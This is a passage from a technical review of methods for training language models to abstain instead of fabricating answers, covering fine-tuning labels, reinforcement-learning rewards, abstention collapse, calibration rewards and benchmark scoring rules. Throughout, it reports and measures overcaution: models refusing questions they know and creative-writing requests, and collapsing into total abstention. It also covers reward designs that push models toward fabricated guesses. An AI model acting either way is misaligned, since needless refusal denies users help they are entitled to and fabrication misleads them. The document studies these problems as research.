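The table shows the effect of the cut-off on 100 invented questions. The model gets 30 of them right every time, 20 right 70% of the time, 20 right 40% of the time and 10 right 10% of the time, and it never gets the other 20 right. The calculation assumes that the model learns to follow the labels perfectly and otherwise knows as much as it did before training.

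| Cut-off | Right | Wrong | Refused | Right answers lost to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 53 | 27 | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 44 | 6 | 50 | 9 |
| 100% | 30 | 0 | 70 | 23 |

Raising the cut-off from 10% to 100% removes all 27 remaining fabrications but also loses 23 right answers. The best cut-off depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1 point, the scores from top to bottom are 6, 26, 38 and 30, so the 50% cut-off is best. With a penalty of 9 points, only the 100% cut-off scores above zero. The ideal cut-off is the correctness threshold, but a developer who fixes it in the training data applies the same cut-off to every user.

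Ten samples also give a noisy estimate. A model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly will get all ten right only 35% of the time, so with a 100% cut-off it would usually learn to refuse that question. With a 10% cut-off, a question it gets right 5% of the time has a 40% chance of being labelled as known.

Cheng and colleagues labelled the data at ten different cut-offs and put the corresponding confidence level in the prompt, so that users could make the trained model more or less cautious without retraining it. Yang and colleagues used no cut-off and instead made one training example from each sampled answer. If nine of ten answers are right, the training data contains nine right answers and one refusal for the same question.

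### Measuring prudence and over-refusal

Yang and colleagues compared each model's answers before and after this training. Their prudence score is the share of questions the model declines after training, out of those it failed to answer correctly both times. Their over-conservativeness score is the share it declines after training, out of those it answered correctly before. The honesty score is the average of prudence and 100% minus over-conservativeness, so a model that never refuses and one that always refuses both score 50%.

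The table gives results for Llama 2 13B Chat on TriviaQA after training on 8,000 questions.

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt that allows refusals | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Refusals below a 10% cut-off | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| The same, with confidence stated in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| One training example per sample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

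Training separated the two kinds of question better than the prompt did. Adding a phrase such as "I'm absolutely certain" to known answers raised prudence by 11 points with little extra over-refusal. The last method probably refused more because it effectively sets a higher cut-off for answering. If a model gets four of ten samples right, most of its training examples for that question are refusals, whereas the 10% cut-off would teach it to answer.

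Cheng and colleagues' stricter cut-off led to much more over-refusal. After supervised fine-tuning, their model gave wrong answers to only 6.0% of the test questions, but it refused to answer another 19.2% that it had earlier answered correctly ten times out of ten. These made up 43% of the questions it reliably knew. Larger models did better. For Llama 2 70B Chat, which knew more of the answers to begin with, such refusals made up 10.8% of the test questions.

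Preference training made the model less likely to refuse questions it could answer. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on half the data and then applied DPO to pairs of answers to the other half. They ranked the right answer above a refusal when the model knew the answer, and a refusal above the model's wrong answer when it didn't. The share of test questions answered correctly rose from 28.6% to 39.3%, while correct refusals fell from 46.2% to 38.6%. Supervised fine-tuning only gives the model responses to imitate, whereas these pairs also show it that refusing a known question is a mistake.

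Cheng and colleagues' main measure, the "truthful rate", counts both correct answers and refusals of questions labelled as unknown. It can reward excessive caution. On Natural Questions, their strict cut-off labelled 75.4% of the questions as unknown, so a model that refused everything would have scored 75.4%, higher than the 72.3% reached by the best of their trained models.

### Labels for one model at one moment

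Whether a label such as "unknown" is correct depends on the model. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on data labeled according to its own knowledge, and on data labeled according to what two other models knew. Its truthful rate on TriviaQA was 74.8% with its own labels, 69.0% with labels from Mistral 7B, and 61.9% with labels from Baichuan2 7B. The data labeled for the other models also contained more refusals, which made the model more cautious, so the mismatch in knowledge may not explain the whole drop.

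The labels also go out of date if developers continue training after sorting the questions. The model may learn some of the missing facts or forget facts it knew, but its refusals still reflect the old labels. It can also stop refusing. *SEAT* (2025) tested whether models that learn new facts in fine-tuning still decline questions on which they have no information. With ordinary fine-tuning, refusal rates fell below 5% on two test sets and below 20% on a third. R-Tuning and two methods designed to limit forgetting did no better. The study's own method, which restricts changes to the model's internal representations, preserved nearly all the refusals while the model still recalled 99.1% of the facts it was tested on.

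Training a model to abstain can reduce what it is able to answer. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) cites Yang and colleagues' evidence of this and trains only a small set of added parameters, which output a confidence score. Developers can choose the confidence cut-off for abstaining after training and change it later, but they still have to recalculate or retrain the score when the underlying model changes.

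### Uncertainty or the look of the question

A model could reduce its training loss by learning which kinds of question usually have refusals as targets, without using information about what it knows. For example, it might refuse questions that contain unusual names or concern recent research. This would work on test questions that resemble the training data, but the model would still fabricate answers to familiar-looking questions when it lacks the facts.

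Many tests of transfer can't rule this out. R-Tuning raised refusal rates to between 87% and 99% on three sets of unanswerable questions, compared with 1–35% after ordinary fine-tuning. Those sets contained no answerable questions, and neither did the factual tests that Song and colleagues used. Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuned model refused 98% of questions about invented entities, but the model already refused 92% before fine-tuning when the prompt allowed it to.

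Yang and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, whose answers the models could not know, and 1,000 easy questions that the original model had written and could answer. The model that stated its confidence in words refused 79.9% of the first set and 3.6% of the second. Since the two sets differ in subject and difficulty, a model could tell them apart without using its own uncertainty. Natural Questions is a fairer test because its known and unknown questions come from the same source. The method with one example per sample had a prudence score of 64.7% on Natural Questions, close to its score on TriviaQA, but its over-conservativeness was 24.4%, up from 15.9% on TriviaQA.

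The 2026 tests of Recall Rewrite use equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. One set has questions with false premises, another has questions about invented concepts, and the third has real questions with nouns replaced by invented ones. The refusal rates in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Questions | Original answers: unanswerable refused | Original answers: answerable refused | Recall Rewrite: unanswerable refused | Recall Rewrite: answerable refused |
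|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% | 12% | 64% | 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% | 12% | 66% | 27% |
| Replaced nouns | 51% | 24% | 79% | 47% |

The model learned to refuse more questions of every kind. The overall share it handled correctly fell by 1.8 points on the false-premise set and rose by 3.8 and 2.6 points on the other two. Most of the change therefore came from greater caution rather than from distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions better. Some refusals of answerable questions may have been right, because a model with 4 billion parameters won't know every answer.

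Recall Rewrite also made the model refuse 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing. A model doesn't need to know a fact to write a story, so these refusals suggest it had partly learned to refuse certain kinds of request. The training data may have encouraged this, since the procedure also treats the rules of a verse form as knowledge the base model might lack.

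A model that learns to refuse a subject may still answer questions about parts of it. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, tested several ways of making models abstain on chosen concepts. The models abstained on more than 80% of questions about those concepts, but the rate dropped by 19% for narrower concepts within them.

Evidence also suggests that abstention training can use a real signal of uncertainty. In the trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues, models learned to refuse unfamiliar questions only when the refusals in their training data were responses to unfamiliar questions. SEAL's reject token had a probability below 0.1 on 75.2% of the questions a model knew, and was among the three most probable tokens on 77.8% of those it didn't. All the questions came from PopQA, so the model could not have used their source to tell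 which ones it knew, though it might have used the fame of the people in them. Huang and colleagues also tested replacing the model's whole answer with a refusal when it output the token. With this method, the model refused more unknown questions than it did with R-Tuning and answered more known ones correctly.

Familiarity is still only a rough guide to whether a model knows a particular fact. A stricter test would ask for the birthdays of two equally famous people, only one of which the model knows. If the model declined to answer only the question about the birthday it didn't know, neither the wording nor the person's fame could explain the difference.

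## Reinforcement learning that rewards abstention or accurate confidence

If a model learns to guess because errors and abstentions score the same, the obvious fix is to score them differently. In April 2023 Goldberg suggested giving very high scores to correct answers, "medium-low" scores to abstentions and strongly negative scores to wrong answers. Goldberg warned that a model might never say "I don't know" during training, leaving no abstentions to reward, or might learn to say it too often. Experiments since 2025 have run into both problems.

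### What the reward does to a group of answers

Most of these experiments use GRPO, which calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting its group's average reward from its own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For example, a model might try a question eight times, answering correctly once, answering incorrectly five times and abstaining twice.

If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The right answer then has an advantage of +2.65, while each error and each abstention has an advantage of −0.38, so training discourages abstentions as much as errors.

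If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, the average falls to −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.707. The right answer now has an advantage of +2.12, each wrong answer −0.71 and each abstention +0.71. An abstention still scores 0, but that is now above the average. With five right answers, one wrong answer and two abstentions, the average would be +0.5 and each abstention would have an advantage of −0.71. Abstaining therefore has a positive advantage only when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which corresponds to a correctness threshold of 50%.

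A negative score for wrong answers does not encourage abstention if abstentions get the same score. Scoring +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else produces the same advantages as scoring 1 and 0, because GRPO's normalisation cancels the difference.

### A fixed reward for abstaining

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They took the training questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. The table shows the average percentages of right and wrong answers. Nearly all the remaining replies were abstentions.

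| Model | Documents | Prompt only: right / wrong | Right-or-wrong reward: right / wrong | Three-level reward: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |

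The paper's headline result, a drop in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, is for Llama on CRAG with documents. The tests without documents are closer to capability misalignment, because the model has to rely on its own knowledge. In those tests, Llama's errors fell by more than half, and its right answers fell by only about one point compared with prompting. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-level reward lowered both models' right answers by 6 to 10 points but lowered their wrong answers by 29 to 58 points.

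The trained Llama model abstained selectively. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time and fabricated an answer the other 15.5%. On school mathematics, which was not in its training data, it abstained on only 2.7% of problems and got 84.6% right. A copy fine-tuned to refuse unknown questions abstained on 91.3% of the same math problems.

Some of the improvement came from more correct answers. On questions comparing two named things, Llama's errors fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, mostly because its correct answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%. Its abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%.

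The best reward for abstaining depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and abstaining scores *a*, then answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*) / 2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *a* with Llama on CRAG.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
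| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The researchers concluded that a reward of 0 was best, but their main score subtracts one point per error, as the training reward does when a is 0. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the three models would score −23.0, −1.6 and 3.1 per 100 questions, and a reward of 0.5 would be best.

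The same reward can have very different effects on different models. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
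|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

With an abstention reward of −0.5, a blind guess among four options breaks even with abstaining, so it makes sense that neither model abstained. At 0.3, Qwen made far fewer errors, while Granite stopped answering altogether. Before training and without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% of questions right and Qwen 67.5%. Answering every question was therefore worse than always abstaining for Granite once the threshold reached 50%, but still slightly better for Qwen at 65%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the contrast at 0.3 is too large to be chance.

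Jha and colleagues also ran into Goldberg's other problem, which was that reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training, even when the prompt allowed it. After training, it never abstained, although its accuracy rose to 66%.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model to answer "I don't know" to a random 30% of questions, so that it would sometimes abstain during reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, this version got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. Its share of right answers was 31 points lower than that of the version that never abstained, and its share of wrong answers was 8 points lower. Fine-tuning can introduce abstentions for reinforcement learning to build on, but random ones don't teach the model when to abstain.

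### How abstention takes over

A fixed reward for abstention can lead to total abstention because many groups of attempts contain no right answer. Suppose six of a model's eight attempts at a question are wrong and two are abstentions. If an error earns −1 and an abstention earns 0, each error has an advantage of −0.58 and each abstention +1.73. The advantages would be the same if an abstention earned −0.99, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which shrinks in proportion to the difference between the two rewards. In these groups, the size of the abstention reward makes no difference as long as it is above the reward for an error.

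Gao and colleagues found that such groups were the most common kind affecting abstention early in training. The model learned to abstain before it learned to answer better, a failure they call the "abstention trap". When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the three-level reward in batches of 64, it quickly reached 100% abstention. Accuracy also dropped early with larger batches, but less severely.

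Once every attempt in a group is an abstention, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The model receives no signal to start answering again, even on questions it could get right.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, saw the same failure in search agents, which look up information over several steps before answering. They gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for an abstention. To maximize its expected score, an agent should abstain only if its chance of being right is below 5%. But when they applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without preparation, the agent abstained on 99.9% of questions. An untrained search agent fails often, so it probably produces many groups without a right answer. In those groups, a reward of 0.05 has the same effect as a much larger one.

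The agent's starting ability greatly affected how often it abstained. When the researchers first fine-tuned it on 5,000 example searches from a stronger model, it abstained on only 44% of questions, even with a fixed reward as high as 0.8.

### Rewards that adapt to the question

If the reward for abstaining is fixed, a model gets the same reward for abstaining on an easy question as on one it has no chance of answering. Several methods instead adjust the reward based on an estimate of how well the model can answer each question.

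KARL, the method by Gao and colleagues, uses the group of attempts at a question to judge whether the model can solve it. If any attempt is right, errors and abstentions both earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and errors −1. To avoid the abstention trap, the first stage of training applies this rule to half the data and a right-or-wrong reward to the other half. The second stage applies this rule to all the data.

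*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three-level reward but then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of abstentions, where p̂ is the share of right answers among non-abstaining attempts. The researchers first tried adding this term to the reward, but a higher reward for abstaining also raises the group's average, which weakens the signal from rare right answers on hard questions. Changing the advantage directly avoids this.

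AWA-RL, the method by Zhang and colleagues, estimates p, the agent's chance of answering correctly, before this training begins. It sets the base reward for abstaining to

1 − p^γ

where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, answering pays when p is above 50%. With γ = 0.2, it pays above about 25%. If the agent abstains more often than expected across a batch, the reward falls, and it can drop below the 0 points for an error. This reverses the advantage of abstaining even in groups without a right answer, which a small positive reward can't do.

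The table applies each method to the earlier group of one right answer, five errors and two abstentions. For AWA-RL, it assumes p = 12.5%, γ = 0.2 and no batch adjustment.

| Method | Right answer | Each error | Each abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Three-level reward | +2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| KARL | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| TIAR | +2.12 | −0.71 | +1.37 |
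| AWA-RL | +2.38 | −0.63 | +0.39 |

If a model gets even one attempt right, KARL discourages abstention as much as the right-or-wrong reward does. A model with a 20% chance of being right on each of eight attempts gets at least one right 83% of the time, so KARL would usually train it to answer. TIAR encourages or discourages abstention more strongly but leaves the threshold at 50%.

The table compares KARL to the three-level reward on Natural Questions, and AWA-RL to a fixed abstention reward of 0.2 on questions that require several searches. The search agent had been fine-tuned on the example searches in both cases.

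| Method and model | Fixed reward: right / wrong / abstained | Adaptive reward: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| KARL, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 |
| KARL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |
| AWA-RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 48.8 / 27.3 / 23.9 | 52.9 / 27.9 / 19.2 |

KARL recovered many of the right answers that the fixed reward had suppressed, but it also brought back errors. With a penalty of 1 point per error, KARL scored 26.0 for Llama, compared with 23.4 for the fixed reward, but only 2.1 for Qwen, compared with 6.8. KARL ranked higher for both models on Gao and colleagues' own reliability score, which penalises heavy abstention more. KARL also did less damage to other abilities than the fixed reward did. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Llama's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4% with the fixed reward but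 only to 62.5% with KARL.

AWA-RL raised the share of correct answers by about four percentage points with almost the same error rate. Its advantage was smaller when the agent abstained more. A fixed reward of 0.4 produced 46.9% correct and 19.3% wrong answers, while AWA-RL with a courage of 0.5 produced 48.4% correct and 21.0% wrong. AWA-RL helped most clearly in training from scratch, where it avoided the collapse and reached 45.9% correct and 29.5% wrong.

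The evidence for TIAR is weaker. On 17 of 31 AbstentionBench datasets, the Llama model trained with TIAR abstained more appropriately than the one trained with the three-level reward, and average accuracy was practically the same. Each result comes from a single training run of 20 steps. Applying the adjustment at 30% strength produced a worse model than applying it at 0%, 50% or 100%, which suggests that much of the variation is noise.

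### Rewarding useful refusals

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) base the reward on whether a question can be answered, rather than on whether the model knows the answer. One of their unanswerable questions asks for the value of x² + y without defining y. On such questions, the model gets 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it also correctly identifies what is missing. On answerable questions, it gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining.

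The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on examples of this behaviour and then applied the reward. Refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the model correctly identified the problem in 55.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 0.6%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, and needless refusals rose slightly, from 18.8% to 20.4%. A version trained without unanswerable questions reached 67.5% accuracy but almost never refused, so learning to refuse still meant giving up some accuracy.

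Without the penalty for needless refusals, the model refused 36.2% of the answerable questions. But the penalty makes this reward unsuitable for reducing capability misalignment. If a question has an answer that the model doesn't know, a fabrication earns 0 and an honest "I don't know" earns −1, so guessing is the better strategy however small the chance of being right. Abstain-R1 can teach a model to notice a missing detail in a question while encouraging it to make up facts it doesn't know, such as a person's birthday.

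### Why the anchor does not prevent collapse

Reinforcement learning usually includes a KL penalty that anchors the model to its starting version. This penalty can fail to stop a model that used to answer most questions from abstaining on all of them. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show why in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*.

They describe the decision to answer with a score v, so that the model answers with probability σ(v) and otherwise abstains. Let q be the chance that its answer is right, L the penalty for an error, v₀ the score before training and β the strength of the anchor. For a single question, training changes v in proportion to

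σ′(v) × [q − (1 − q) × L − β × (v − v₀)], where σ′(v) = σ(v) × (1 − σ(v))

Inside the brackets, q − (1 − q) × L is the expected score for answering, and the term with β pulls the model back towards the starting model. The factor σ′(v) multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts.

Suppose the model originally answered 90% of the time, so v₀ is about 2.2. When the answer rate has fallen to 50%, the anchor's pull is 0.25 × 2.2 × β, or 0.55β. At a rate of 0.1%, v is about −6.9 and the pull is only 0.0091β. The pull is about 60 times weaker at 0.1% than at 50%, even though the model is about four times as far from its starting point.

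The KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the starting model, also does little to discourage total abstention. It is averaged over the trained model's outputs, so for a model that never answers, it depends only on how often the starting model abstained. If the starting model abstained 10% of the time, the penalty is log(1/0.1), or 2.3, times β. With a typical β of 0.01, that is 0.023 points per question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 point, and an abstention earns 0. If 40% of the starting model's answers are right, it loses an average of 0.18 points per question, so total abstention scores better even after the penalty. A penalty averaged over the starting model's outputs would grow without limit as the trained model stopped answering, but standard training does not use one.

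If each question had its own separate v, the model would still learn to answer the questions it knows. Collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- Abstention is one of the actions the model can take during training.
- The questions share a limited internal signal, so that learning to abstain on unknown questions also makes the model abstain on known ones.

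Under these conditions, Che and colleagues prove a "collapse law". The average reward starts below zero and rises towards it, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. A developer watching this curve would see steady improvement while the model gradually stopped answering.

GRPO causes another problem when answers become rare. In a group with seven abstentions and one answer, the answer has an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty for wrong answers. A developer might set a penalty of 9 so that the model answers only when it is at least 90% confident, but in such groups the model learns a threshold of 50%.

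The researchers tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions. The model's first token had to be either answer or refuse, and the training mixture included enough difficult questions to make answering everything a losing strategy. On 500 separate questions from the group the model was good at, the median probability of answering fell from essentially 100% to below 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

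In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the difficult questions and kept everything else, including the anchor, the same. The model continued to answer the questions it knew. This is strong evidence that penalties on difficult questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It barely answered for about 6,000 steps, then recovered on most of the questions it knew.

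The experiments used only one family of models and mixtures designed to cause the collapse, and they did not test refusals in free text. TruthRL shows that a similar reward can work. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL's training data may not have met the first condition, especially with retrieved documents. That may not fully explain the result, because before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got only 39% of its answers right on CRAG without documents, so answering everything would have lost points on those test questions. Yet after training it still answered about a third of them. The conditions seem to identify when collapse is a risk, but batch size, training length and the starting model also affect whether it happens.

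### Rewarding accurate confidence

As a fix, Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model always answers and reports its confidence, and training rewards both correctness and accurate confidence. Abstention happens only in use, when the developer withholds answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. Because the model reports its confidence on every question, it keeps receiving a training signal about that confidence even when it is very low. The developer can also change the threshold without retraining the model.

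Damani, Puri and colleagues had already proposed a reward of this kind in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), under the name RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer.

Like the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining, the Brier score is proper, so honest reporting gets the best expected score. If the answer's true chance of being right is q, the expected penalty is

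q × (1 − c)² + (1 − q) × c²

and it is smallest when c = q. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 if the model reports 60%, 0.33 if it reports 90% and 0.40 if it reports 100%. Without the Brier term, overstating confidence would cost nothing.

The correctness term is also necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence loses 0.24 points on average. It could avoid the penalty by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Adding 1 point for a right answer removes this incentive. If the model is right with probability q and reports that confidence, its expected reward is q − q × (1 − q), or q², which rises with accuracy.

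But q² is almost flat near zero, so improving on the hardest questions raises the reward only slightly. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier term. They used a weight of 2, which changes the expected reward to q + q².

In tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this reward increased the share of questions the model would answer from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%, and it improved the Brier score from 0.27 to 0.22. The confidence came from a small probe that reads the model's activations, so these results do not show that the model could state its confidence accurately in words.

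### What right-or-wrong rewards do to confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) affects calibration and compared several ways to repair it in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with its reasoning mode off. They measured the model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its own output. During GRPO training with a right-or-wrong reward, average confidence on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, rose from about 88% to over 98%.

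The table shows averages over five sets of mathematics problems. DCPO is the method the researchers propose, and their "positive calibration error" (PCE) is meant to measure only overconfidence.

| Training | Type of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Probability | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 |
| GRPO | Probability | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 |
| Starting model | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 |
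| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.126 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes calibration worse, but their results are mixed. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell for both the model's probabilities and its stated confidence because accuracy rose by about 11 points. PCE rose for the probabilities but fell for stated confidence. The PCE figures are also hard to interpret because one of them conflicts with the published definition. PCE is defined as counting only some of the gaps that make up the ECE, so it can't be larger than the ECE, but it is for GRPO's probabilities. The researchers may have averaged over only the overconfident answers.

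The model got worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence, where 0.5 is no better than chance. After training, the model's stated confidence was almost no help in judging which answers to trust. This ability matters more for fabrication than the average gap between confidence and accuracy, because a model must identify its doubtful answers to abstain on them.

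Ma and colleagues explain the rise in confidence much as Xie and colleagues explained sharpening: a model can earn the highest reward by putting all its probability on one right answer. It may then be just as confident in its wrong answers to similar problems.

RLCR corrected much of the problem. Its stated confidence had less than half the ECE of GRPO's and a higher AUROC, at 0.753. Its average accuracy was about one point lower, but the loss was larger on some tests. On the 2024 AIME, RLCR scored 32.8% and GRPO 40.0%. That difference could be due to chance because the contest has only 30 problems, but RLCR was also less accurate on all three programming tests.

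The researchers attribute the loss to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. In an overconfident model, changes that make right answers more likely also tend to raise confidence, while changes that improve calibration lower it. A single reward for the whole output mixes these signals. DCPO separates them by applying the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence.

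DCPO's calibration reward is the negative distance between the model's stated confidence and a target. The target combines the accuracy of a group of attempts with the correctness of the individual answer. Group accuracy, such as six right out of eight, gives a steadier estimate of the model's chance of being right than a single result does. In an ablation, the combined target gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128, compared with 0.138 for individual correctness alone and 0.209 for group accuracy alone.

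Unlike the Brier score, distance from an individual result is not a proper score. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected distance is 0.48 if the model reports 60% but only 0.40 if it reports 100%. The proof that DCPO leads to accurate confidence assumes a proper score, so it does not cover this part of the reward. The measured calibration was still good, but this may not carry over to questions where the model's chance of success is often near 50%.

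### The need for checkable answers

All these methods depend on knowing whether an answer is right, and some need more than that.

| Method | What training requires |
|---|---|
| Three-level reward | A verdict of right, wrong or abstained on each reply |
| KARL and TIAR | The same verdict on several attempts at each question |
| AWA-RL | The same verdicts, and an estimate of the agent's success rate on each question before this training |
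| Abstain-R1 | A label saying whether each question is answerable, and a reference explanation of what is missing |
| RLCR and DCPO | A verdict of right or wrong, and one stated confidence per answer |

Open-ended chat requests, such as trip advice or a summary of someone's career, rarely come with a reference answer to compare against. The reply may also contain twenty claims, of which seventeen are true, two are false and one is a matter of opinion. A single reward would apply equally to the true claims and the fabrications, and a single confidence score would not show the user which claims to doubt. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward with three outcomes is poorly suited to long answers.

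In several of these experiments, a language model judged answers by comparing them with reference answers. Without those references, it may miss errors as human raters do, and so reward guessing more often. If the judge marks half of the wrong answers as correct, the three-level reward no longer discourages guessing.

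## Changing the tests, and how often current models fabricate

Training a model to abstain usually lowers its score on any test that counts only right answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the main tests. They propose "open rubrics", which are scoring rules written into each question for right answers, errors and abstentions. Anyone who runs an existing test can add these rules without writing new questions.

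### How an open rubric works

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts 1 for an error, the added text could state this scoring and instruct the model to abstain when it is less than 50% likely to be right. For an ordinary accuracy test, the text would tell the model to make its best guess.

Testers who penalise errors have traditionally done so only when marking, so the model has to work out how bad an error would be, which depends on the situation. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but give no numbers.

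An open rubric also lets evaluators measure a model's knowledge separately from its caution. GPT-5-mini scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA because it often abstained, but when the prompt asked both models for their best guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

### The experiment in *Nature*

Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics in the same experiment as their consistency check, which makes a model abstain when its two answers to a question disagree. In February 2026 they gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models, first without mentioning scoring, then with stated correctness thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. These thresholds correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points per error.

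The table shows the average score per 100 questions without and with the check.

| Model | Scoring not stated, no penalty | Scoring not stated, penalty of 1 | Scoring stated, no penalty | Scoring stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

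The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. When the scoring was stated, the check raised every score, including the one with no penalty for errors. Abstaining is pointless without a penalty, so in that case the researchers used a different check, in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The gain of one or two points there comes from having a second attempt.

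Stating the penalty in the prompt helped even without the check. GPT-5's score with a 1-point penalty rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22, without any retraining. Both models must have had some usable sign of which answers were doubtful, and they used it better when the prompt stated the penalty.

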